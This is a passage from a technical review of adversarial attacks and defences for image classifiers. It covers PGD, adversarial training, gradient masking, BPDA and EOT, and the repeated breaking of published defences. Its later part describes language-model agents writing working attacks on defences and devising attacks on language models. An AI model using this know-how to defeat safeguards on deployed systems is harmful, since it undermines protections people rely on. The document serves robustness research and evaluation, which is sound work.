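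Accuracy differs by at most 0.9 points between the settings. The researchers settled on 40 steps of 0.01 with five restarts. This attack computes up to 200 gradients for each image and took 30 minutes on four graphics processors. Raising the restarts to 20 lowered the accuracy only to 62.3%.

A flat curve like this is encouraging, but it covers only the range that the evaluator tried. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a CIFAR-10 model whose accuracy under PGD fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% with 100 steps and no restarts. By the doubling test, the attack had apparently converged. Marius Mosbach then ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts on 1,000 of the test images and measured an accuracy of 52.9%. Using a different 1,000 images would typically change such a figure by about 1.6 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop.

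Restarts can greatly increase the chance of finding an adversarial example. If a run succeeds on an image with probability $q$, all $R$ independent runs fail with probability $(1-q)^R$. For $q = 10\%$, the probability of failure falls from 90% with one run to 12% with 20 runs. For $q = 0.1\%$, it is still 37% with 1,000 runs. Adding more steps to a run doesn't help if it has converged to a local maximum of the loss where the model still classifies the image correctly.

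### The margin loss

PGD can climb any function that rises as the model gets closer to an error. Mądry and colleagues mostly used the cross-entropy loss, but a higher cross-entropy doesn't always mean an error is closer. When the cat photograph from the first section produced logits of 2.5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for frog, the loss was 1.00 and the model was wrong. Logits of 0.1, 0 and 0 give a higher loss, 1.03, but the model still classifies the photograph as a cat. Cross-entropy depends on the probability of the correct class, and in the second case the other two classes split the remaining probability equally, so neither exceeds it.

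The margin is negative exactly when the model is wrong. It is −0.5 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. With two classes, a signed step is the same for either function, because the cross-entropy is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, which rises whenever the margin $m$ falls. With more classes, the two functions can have gradients with different signs.

Carlini and Wagner introduced the margin as an attack objective after comparing seven candidates. For a targeted attack on class $t$, they minimised

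$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Big).$$

The inner difference is the highest score among the other classes minus the target class's score. With $\kappa = 0$, the function stops falling once the two scores are equal. A larger $\kappa$ makes the attack continue until the target's score is higher by $\kappa$, which produces confident errors that are more likely to fool other models.

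Carlini and Wagner wanted the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so they minimised the size of the change plus a constant $c$ times the objective. On MNIST, with random target classes and projected gradient descent, the changes had an average ℓ2 length of 3.41 with the margin objective and 4.11 with cross-entropy. They argued that cross-entropy did worse because its gradient is tiny near the clean image and grows exponentially as the search approaches a misclassification, so a constant large enough to get the search moving is far too large later on.

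This explanation doesn't apply to PGD with signed steps, which has no such constant and takes steps of equal size. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on their own models, Carlini and Wagner's objective reduced accuracy slightly less than cross-entropy did. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 46.8% after 30 steps with Carlini and Wagner's objective and 45.8% after 20 steps with cross-entropy. On MNIST, after 40 steps with each, it was 94.0% and 93.2%, respectively. Cross-entropy has a different weakness on very confident models, whose gradients can become so small that the computer rounds them to zero.

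### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Before 2017, training on adversarial examples had produced networks that resisted one-step attacks but few others. Kurakin and colleagues had trained an ImageNet network that kept 74.5% accuracy under a single step towards the least likely class at 8/255, but only 3.0% under repeated steps. They also tried training on examples from the repeated attack, but this did not help, and they suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

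Mądry and colleagues began with a statement of what the training should achieve. Writing $\theta$ for the network's weights, they set the goal as

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from the first section, and the outer minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing weights that minimize the average of these worst losses. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s. FGSM training is the special case that replaces the inner problem with its linear approximation.

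If the worst loss on an image is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the correct class has more than half the probability everywhere in the ball, so no allowed change can cause an error. But PGD may miss the true maximum, so a low loss under PGD does not guarantee this.

Training needs the gradient of the inner maximum with respect to the weights, and this looks awkward because the worst $\delta$ moves whenever the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, removes the difficulty. If a single change $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, and the loss is smooth enough, then

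$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \delta^*, y).$$

The trainer can find the perturbed image with the highest loss, treat it as fixed, and take an ordinary training step on it. A simple example shows why the image can be treated as fixed. Suppose the loss is $\theta\delta$, with $\delta$ between −1 and 1. Its maximum over $\delta$ is $|\theta|$, which has slope 1 when $\theta$ is positive. That maximum occurs at $\delta = 1$, and fixing $\delta$ there gives the loss $\theta$, which also has slope 1.

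Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, because the loss has kinks where ReLU units switch on or off, and PGD finds local maxima rather than the global one. Mądry and colleagues argued that training will practically never land exactly on a kink, and that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, so the training step at least reduces the loss for an attacker confined to that region. This argument doesn't rule out that a worse example elsewhere in the ball becomes more damaging. As practical evidence, they reported that the loss under PGD fell steadily during training.

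In each training step, the trainer runs PGD on a batch of images using the current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed images. One random start per image is enough because each image gets a new one in every pass through the data. With seven PGD steps, as on CIFAR-10, each update needs about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

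For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and trained with seven PGD steps of 2/255 each. The table compares the same wide network trained in three different ways.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

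The FGSM-trained network would rank far above the other two if FGSM were the only test. It is more accurate under FGSM than on clean images because it has learned to recognise the narrow set of pictures that FGSM makes. Seven steps of PGD reduce its accuracy to zero.

Compared with ordinary training, PGD training lowers the network's clean accuracy by 7.9 points and raises its accuracy under 20-step PGD by more than 42. The PGD-trained network's accuracy drops 4.2 points when the attack goes from 7 steps to 20, so the 7-step attack used in training was too short to measure its worst-case accuracy. Seven steps of 2/255 cover 14/255, less than the ball's width of 16/255, whereas 20 steps can cross it more than twice. Mądry and colleagues reported that other settings didn't lower the accuracy much further. They called the robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory", and later attacks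 have lowered the model's accuracy further.

The MNIST network was trained against PGD attacks with a much larger budget of 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1, using 40 steps of size 0.01. It classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly.

| Attack on the MNIST network | Steps | Runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
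| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The error rises from 4.4% in the top row to 10.7% in the bottom row. More steps and more runs each increased the error, and twenty runs of 40 steps caused more errors than one run of 100 steps. The strongest attack computed up to 2,000 gradients for each digit, compared with one for FGSM.

Mądry and colleagues also looked inside the MNIST network to see how it resisted such large changes. It used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of these had a single non-zero weight. Followed by a ReLU unit, such a filter computes $\max(0, ax - b)$ for each pixel and outputs zero for any pixel below a threshold. Changes to a dark pixel therefore don't affect the filter's output unless they lift the pixel over the threshold. This suits digits made of nearly pure black and white, but CIFAR-10 photographs have no comparable gap between their colour values.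 When the researchers built such filters into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

Network size also mattered. Small networks trained on PGD examples sometimes predicted the same class for every image, even though they could learn the task from clean images. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% and its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.7% to 45.8%. These results partly support Kurakin and colleagues' guess about size.

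### The first-order conjecture

All these scores are upper bounds, so how informative they are depends on how close PGD comes to the worst allowed change. The loss of a deep network could have many local maxima of very different heights, and the result of a run would then depend mostly on its random starting point. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images, using 100,000 random starting points per image and continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. They did this on both ordinary and PGD-trained networks.

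For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range without outliers. The runs reached different maxima, which were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the perturbations leading to them were nearly at right angles to each other. On the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The loss at the maxima was much lower for the PGD-trained networks than for the ordinary ones.

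From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, which uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, will find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does. A network that withstands PGD should then withstand all first-order attacks. They compared this with cryptography, where a system need only be safe from attackers with limited computing power. They thought first-order attacks included every attack then in use, because nearly all optimisation in machine learning relies on gradients.

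They acknowledged that the experiment couldn't exclude isolated maxima with much higher loss. If 100,000 runs on an image find no such maximum, the chance that a random start leads to one is probably below 3 in 100,000. But in 3,072 dimensions, even a wide region can have a tiny volume. A box that spans 99% of the ball's width in every direction fills only $0.99^{3072}$ of the ball's volume, about 4 parts in $10^{14}$. If PGD reaches a higher maximum only from inside such a box, 100,000 random starts will almost certainly miss it.

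Runs that reach similar losses can also differ in whether they fool the model. If an image's maxima all lie close to the point where the model starts to err, a small difference in loss decides whether a run succeeds. This is how 20 restarts could still lower the MNIST network's accuracy by 2.5 points, about 250 of the 10,000 test digits, even though the losses were tightly grouped. The losses were also measured on only ten images, using networks with ordinary or PGD training, so we can't infer from them how the loss behaves on a network with some other defence.

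For the MNIST network the conjecture has held up fairly well. Mądry's group invited the public to attack a released model, and later white-box attacks on the leaderboard of *mnist challenge* (2017) lowered its accuracy by only about a percentage point more than 100-step PGD with 50 restarts did. Mosbach's test with 1,000 restarts doesn't contradict the conjecture either, because every run was PGD, but it does show that the conjecture offers little support for a score from one short run. A later version of the paper by Mądry and colleagues more cautiously calls PGD a "reliable" first-order adversary, where the original had "optimal".

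### What the path of an attack reveals

A PGD run produces a sequence of pictures, but the accuracy figure depends only on whether the model misclassified one of them. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, asked whether the rest of the sequence could be used to distinguish a robust model from a weak one. The experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, and a small network with two convolutional layers. One copy of the network was trained normally, and two others were trained on an equal mix of clean and PGD losses, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2.

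To measure accuracy, Durgule ran 20 steps of size $\varepsilon/4$ from three random starts on all 10,000 test images and kept the worst result for each image.

| Training | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD with ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| PGD with ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The network trained on perturbations of up to 0.1 has almost no robustness to perturbations of 0.2. Mądry and colleagues had seen a similar sharp drop in accuracy on MNIST when perturbations slightly exceeded the limit used in training.

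To study the attack paths, Durgule recorded one PGD run on each of 3,000 correctly classified images per model, noting the loss at every step, the similarity in direction between successive gradients, and the first step at which the model misclassified the image. The ordinary network's loss rose sharply, and most of its errors came at the first step. The two PGD-trained networks had almost the same average loss curves, with final values only 0.052 apart, but their robust accuracy differed by nearly 60 points. Durgule concluded that loss curves don't reliably indicate robustness, but that the timing of the first error clearly separates the models.

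The comparison mixes two budgets. The loss curves come from attacks at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, where the two networks have nearly the same accuracy, while the 60-point gap is at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. One would expect similar curves from models that are about equally robust at the budget tested. The timing of errors can't separate the two networks by much at 0.1 either, because about 85% and 89% of the images they initially classified correctly were still classified correctly after all three runs (robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy).

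The finding about gradient directions is stronger because it holds at a single budget. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the average similarity at the first step (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle) was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. Yet their accuracies differed by only 2.3 points, so steady gradients are a poor substitute for measuring robust accuracy. Durgule also recorded paths at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, which could properly test the claim about loss curves, but published the curves only for 0.1.

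## Defences that stopped the attack without making the model robust (2016–2020)

PGD looks for adversarial examples by following the gradient, so it can miss them if the gradient doesn't lead to them. Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient less useful to the attack but leaves the adversarial examples in place. This raises accuracy under attack but not robust accuracy.

A very small model is enough to show it. Suppose an image is a single number, $x = 0.62$, and the model's margin is $x - 0.55$, so the model is wrong whenever the number is below 0.55. With a budget of 0.1, FGSM lowers the number to 0.52 and succeeds. Now suppose a defender rounds the number to the nearest tenth before passing it to the model. The margin is then $0.6 - 0.55 = 0.05$ for every $x$ between 0.55 and 0.65. The slope at 0.62 is zero, so neither FGSM nor PGD moves at all. But every number below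 0.55 still rounds to 0.5 or less and gives an error. The defended model is wrong on exactly the same inputs as before. (A random start would land on an error 15% of the time here, but with 3,072 colour values that kind of luck is rare.)

### Training on one-step examples

Early defences stopped the attack less deliberately. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on FGSM examples. It classified 76.6% of clean test images correctly, and 88.7% after FGSM changed their colour values by 8/255. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so the FGSM score overstated robust accuracy by at least 12 percentage points.

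Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, and a single step changes the image so simply and predictably that a network can learn to infer the label from the change. The effect disappeared when they trained and tested with a step towards the least likely class, which doesn't use the correct label. Accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% under that attack. The effect also disappeared with repeated steps, presumably because they change images in more varied ways. Kurakin and colleagues advised evaluators who use a one-step attack to replace the correct label with the model's own prediction.

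The MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained in 2014 also leaked labels, but at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ it leaked 79 on 10,000 test images, too few to stand out among the errors the attack caused.

Hiding the label from the attack doesn't make one-step training safe, however. The network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on single steps towards the least likely class had no label leaking, yet repeated steps still defeated it. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained its failure by looking at what the training minimises:

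$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,\ x + \delta_{\text{one-step}}(\theta),\ y)\big].$$

The weights $\theta$ appear twice because they determine both how the attack changes the image and how the network classifies the result. Training can therefore reach a low loss either by making the network robust or by making the loss surface curve so sharply around each image that a single-step attack from there is harmless. Tramèr and colleagues compared this network with an ordinary one of the same design, Inception v3.

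| Measurement | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after one step, as a share of the loss after repeated steps | 19% | 7% |
| Similarity in direction between the one-step and repeated-step changes | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average size of the gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The last row shows that the gradient was larger than before, so the loss had not become flat. However, the gradient predicted the surrounding loss less accurately.

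One-step examples made for the adversarially trained Inception v3 were also weaker against another network, which would not be expected if the model had only learned to recognise such examples. They caused an error rate of 31.1% on a separate, ordinarily trained Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples made for the ordinary Inception v3. Examples made for Inception v4 fooled the adversarially trained network 36.3% of the time, compared with 26.6% for examples made with its own gradient. An attacker who had never seen the defended network therefore lowered the upper bound on its robust accuracy from 73.4% to 63.7%.

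Tramèr and colleagues also proposed an attack that escapes the bent region. It spends part of the budget, $\alpha$, on a random step and the rest on a gradient step from the new point:

$$x' = x + \alpha \, \text{sign}(r), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(x', y)\big),$$

where $r$ is random noise. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, this attack beat FGSM on two adversarially trained Inception networks, and the review takes its success as further evidence of masking, since a random direction shouldn't improve on a good gradient. That inference is shaky. The attack beat FGSM on ordinary networks as well, so its success can't by itself separate a masked gradient from an ordinary one.

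As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples made for other, fixed networks, whose gradients the trained network can't influence. Their best model won the first round of a 2017 competition in which the attackers had no access to the defended networks. They claimed robustness only against such black-box attacks.

Wong, Rice and Kolter revived one-step training in 2020 with *Fast is better than free*. They showed that FGSM training with a random start can make networks about as robust as PGD training does, with far less computation. They also described a sudden collapse they called catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD can drop to zero within one pass through the training data while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network had ended up in the same state.

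*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a way to detect when gradient masking begins during training. At that point, the logits for an image attacked with plain FGSM move far from the logits for the same image attacked with FGSM after a random step. Adding the squared distance between the two sets of logits to the training loss discourages gradient masking.

### Obfuscated gradients

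In these cases masking emerged from training. Other defenders built it into their designs, often without intending to. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They took every paper that argued for white-box robustness without offering a proof. They use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's construction, and they found three forms:

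- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step such as rounding or because of numerical errors.
- Stochastic gradients change from one computation to the next, because the defence makes random choices when it classifies an image.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence feeds the output of one network computation into the next many times over. The chain behaves like an extremely deep network, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control on its way back.

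Against shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which works out the network's output, and a backward pass, which works out how each part contributed to it. BPDA runs the defence unchanged on the forward pass. On the backward pass, it replaces the unusable part with a smooth function that behaves similarly. If a defence processes the image with a function $g$ before handing it to the classifier $f$, and $g(x)$ is close to $x$, the simplest replacement is the identity function, whose slope is 1:

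$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x = \hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x = g(\hat{x})} .$$

In the rounding example, the attacker computes the backward pass as if rounding did nothing. The slope of the margin is then 1 instead of 0, so PGD lowers the number. With steps of 0.04, it goes from 0.62 to 0.58, which still rounds to 0.6, and then to 0.54, which rounds to 0.5. The margin is now −0.05, so the attack has succeeded.

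BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong, so it often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. The forward pass has to stay exact, because otherwise the attack targets a different model. When Athalye and colleagues also used the smooth replacement in the forward pass, the attack failed completely on one defence and was many times less effective on another.

Stochastic gradients call for Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which Athalye and other colleagues had introduced in 2017. The attacker raises the average loss over the defence's random choices $r$, and estimates the gradient of that average from $n$ draws:

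$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x L(f_r(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x), y).$$

Suppose the gradient for one pixel is +3 in 40% of the draws and −1 in the other 60%. The average is 0.6, so the attacker should raise the pixel, but a single draw gives the wrong sign 60% of the time. Averaging 10 independent draws gives the right sign about 83% of the time, and averaging 30 gives it about 96% of the time.

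When a defence makes gradients vanish or explode, the attacker can sometimes avoid differentiating through its long computation. If a function $h$ produces only images that the defence's processing $g$ leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$, the attacker can write the image as $x = h(z)$ and follow the gradient with respect to $z$.

### The nine defences of 2018

The table gives the accuracy that remained for each defence on its own, at a budget its authors had considered.

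| Defence | Obfuscated gradients | Images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
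| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six of these as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken.

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones followed by zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. They reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, and 80% when they added adversarial training with their own attack. BPDA, using a smooth ramp in place of each jump from zero to one, reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. The encoding with adversarial training was therefore less robust than PGD adversarial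 training alone. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had been trained against a weak attack, which left it vulnerable to a stronger one.

Several teams had considered a stronger attack and dismissed it. Random resizing and padding scales each image to a random size and places it at a random position in a larger frame. Its designers attacked a small set of fixed sizes and positions, which left 32.8% accuracy, and called an attack over many more of them "computationally impossible". EOT needs only a sample of the possible sizes and positions, and it reduced the accuracy to 0.0%. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten trials, so a lucky draw can't explain the result. Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off parts of the network. Its designers had tried only a single gradient step, and an attack that averaged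 ten gradients at each step broke it.

PixelDefend uses a model of natural images to replace each input with a more probable image nearby. Its designers reported 46% accuracy and thought that attacking the whole system was impractical because it would take too much computation and the gradients would vanish. An attack using BPDA avoided both problems and reduced the accuracy to 9%.

Defense-GAN works similarly, but replaces the image with the closest one that a generator network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real defence searches for the closest image imprecisely and altered these examples too, so that attack failed. They then used BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of the images. They put the accuracy of the defence's underlying principle at 0%, so its success on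 the other 55% is partly due to the imprecise search.

Local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how an input relates to its neighbours, was proposed for detecting adversarial examples, not as a full defence, though it was argued to be hard to evade. Examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence evaded it even when the attacker did not take the detector into account.

The remaining defences used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce the accuracy of the PGD-trained network below what Mądry and colleagues had claimed. Cascade adversarial training, which trains partly on examples made for an earlier network, also held up, but its designers had claimed only 15% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, about half the usual one. PGD training keeps over 70% at that smaller budget.

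### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues also listed five results that should make an evaluator suspect the attack, because a good attack could not produce them.

1. One-step attacks do better than repeated steps. A white-box attack that may take many steps has every option of a one-step attack and more, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can. Examples made for another model reduced the adversarially trained version of thermometer encoding to 67%, while its designers' white-box attack had left 80%.
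3. An attack with no limit on the change doesn't always succeed. Such an attacker can replace the image with anything, so no classifier should survive.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed. If 100,000 or more random points in the ball include an error, a search guided by a useful gradient should have found one too.
5. A larger budget doesn't bring more success. A much larger ball should contain many more errors.

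Evaluators can check for these signs without knowing how the defence works, but their absence doesn't rule out masking. The FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues doesn't show the first sign, since repeated steps lower its accuracy by 95 points more than a single step does. Its gradients mislead only an attacker who takes one step. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case of masking.

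Many later authors nevertheless treated the checklist as a test that a defence could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample, Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add. Its designers had reported none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 100 ImageNet classes, once with the noise and once without.

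| Network, with a budget of 4/255 | Clean | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 78.1% | 50.9% | – |
| With noise | 82.0% | 60.6% | 44.5% |

The network without noise gives the same gradient every time, so EOT would not change its result. Under ordinary PGD, the noise seems to add almost ten points of robustness. When each gradient is averaged over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network does worse than the plain one. Popovic and colleagues saw the same reversal in all 16 of their comparisons, which covered two architectures, two budgets and several ways of adding the noise. On the other architecture, a vision transformer, the loss was only one or two points.

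They recommended adding EOT to the checklist, and warned that even this wouldn't catch everything.

### From checklists to adaptive attacks

The 2018 paper's more demanding recommendation was that a defender specify the defence completely and then attack it with full knowledge of how it works, which makes the attack adaptive. If the defender then changes the defence, the next attack has to account for the change. Athalye and colleagues compare the final attack to the test set in ordinary machine learning, which a researcher uses only after the model is finished. They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computation, because making a model take ten seconds to attack instead of one does not make it more robust.

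In 2019 Carlini, Athalye, Mądry and other specialists turned such lessons into general guidelines, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The guidelines call for a precise threat model, adaptive attacks (ones designed for the defence being tested), a diverse set of attacks, and evidence that each attack has converged. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, as a popular response to this advice. A fixed set can supply diversity and automatic convergence checks, but it isn't adaptive.

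Defenders took the advice about adaptive attacks. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of defences whose designers tested them this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and broke all of them. They didn't always try to reduce accuracy to zero, but they reduced most of the defences to the accuracy of an undefended or other baseline model. They contacted the designers of every defence beforehand, and all but one team, which didn't reply, acknowledged that the attacks worked.

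All thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked failed, but the sample wasn't random, so this doesn't give a failure rate for all published defences. However, they chose the defences before attacking them and reported every result, and peer reviewers had accepted all thirteen.

Tramèr and colleagues used no new techniques in their attacks. They began with plain gradient descent on the whole defence and added complications only where necessary. They found that simpler attacks usually worked better, partly because it is easier to find out why a simple attack fails. Many of the defences' designers had reused an adaptive attack that had broken some earlier defence, without adjusting it to their own.

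The most common way to repair the designers' attacks was to give them a better objective. Some of these attacks maximised a loss that measured success poorly, so even a perfect optimiser could have reached the highest loss without fooling the model. With gradient masking, by contrast, the objective may be sound but the attack can't maximise it. Attacks on detectors of adversarial examples could use a different objective again. The attacker picks a real photograph from another class, instead of pushing the image across the decision boundary, and changes the image until the network's internal activations resemble those for the photograph, which leaves many detectors with little sign of an attack to detect.

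One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. It keeps the $k$ largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 1$, the outputs (3.0, 1.0, 2.9) become (3.0, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the last output to 3.1, they become (0, 0, 3.1), and everything computed from them jumps. The gradient describes the network only up to the next jump, which may be extremely close. Tramèr and colleagues found that when a loss was hard to differentiate, an attack using only the model's outputs sometimes did better than one using its gradients, which is the second of the 2018 warning signs.

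Many defences combined with adversarial training turned out less robust than adversarial training alone, as thermometer encoding had suggested, although their designers often claimed that the two were stronger together. The cause was again training against an attack that didn't reliably find adversarial examples.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still calls adversarial training empirically robust, but notes that it scales poorly with model size, gives little protection against attacks outside the threat model used in training, and lowers accuracy on clean images. Poor evaluation has persisted. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that it has often held back progress even on small perturbations, which they regard as a toy problem.

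### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the particular defence. Their evidence was that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. This is a good argument against any fixed procedure, but it doesn't settle whether a program could read a defence's code, work out its weak point and write an attack for it, which only people could do in 2020.

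Language-model agents, which can write code, run it and revise it based on the results, have since made this testable. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, from published defences against adversarial images. They filtered more than 600,000 papers for diverse defences with public code and kept the 51 implementations, from 46 papers, that they could get to run. They added 24 implementations from a self-study course, whose code is short and easy to analyse. For each defence, the agent receives the code, a budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its clean accuracy.

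The agent works in four stages, and the number of real-world defences that reached each one shows where it got stuck. These are the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first version of the study, from March 2025:

| Stage | Defences out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient | 22 |
| Make FGSM work | 13 |
| Make PGD work | 11 |

Much of the loss came from ordinary programming. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. The rest came from problems with gradients. In one case the agent wrapped an unusable operation in a made-up gradient that returned the sum of the pixels. This has the form of BPDA, but the replacement doesn't resemble the original operation. Carlini and colleagues report that the agent never found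 the right repair when the gradient existed but pointed the wrong way. At that time, the agents were failing at the part of the job that Tramèr and colleagues had said needed an expert.

The figures rose within months. The July version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the strongest ensemble of agents broke 37% of the real-world defences and 87% of the course exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%, compared with 13% and 75% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newer model improved much more on the messy code of the real-world defences than on the tidy code of the exercises.

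These percentages are hard to read as a measure of skill for several reasons. Some of the defences had published breaks that a model could have seen in training, although giving the agent the relevant attack paper didn't help it much in the March tests. Some fall to generic attacks that need no gradient, so breaking them doesn't require an adaptive attack. A score of 100% may also be unattainable, because the collection includes some adversarially trained models. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.3% clean accuracy, so an attack would have to push it below 43.7% to count, and 20 steps of PGD leave it at 45.8%. The threshold is also a loose test of robust accuracy, since an agent that reduces a model's accuracy from 90% to 44% counts as breaking it even if the true robust accuracy is zero.

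Even so, by mid-2025 agents were writing working attacks on a substantial minority of published defences whose code nobody had prepared for them, and the models have improved a great deal since. In *Claudini* (2026), agents started from more than 30 existing methods for attacking language models and developed new ones that outperformed them, including against a model trained to resist attack. The paper proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum test for any new defence. The 2020 claim by Tramèr and colleagues is therefore no longer true as stated, although their reason for it, that each defence needs its own attack, still holds.

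## Auto-PGD and a new loss function (early 2020)

Designing an adaptive attack requires understanding the defence. In early 2020 Croce and Hein looked instead for an attack that anyone could run on any model without tuning. Most defenders tested their models with PGD, whose results depend on settings the defender chooses. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* traces many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Croce and Hein proposed replacing these with Auto-PGD (APGD), which sets its own step size, and the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) loss.

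Until then, careful evaluators had tuned PGD by hand. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) advises them to try different optimisers, losses and step sizes with a single restart, then use the remaining computation for more restarts. It suggests starting with a step size of 0.1 and dividing it by ten halfway through the run and again three quarters of the way through. But the right schedule depends on the optimiser, the model and the images, so the evaluator has to search again for every new defence.

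### What was wrong with ordinary PGD

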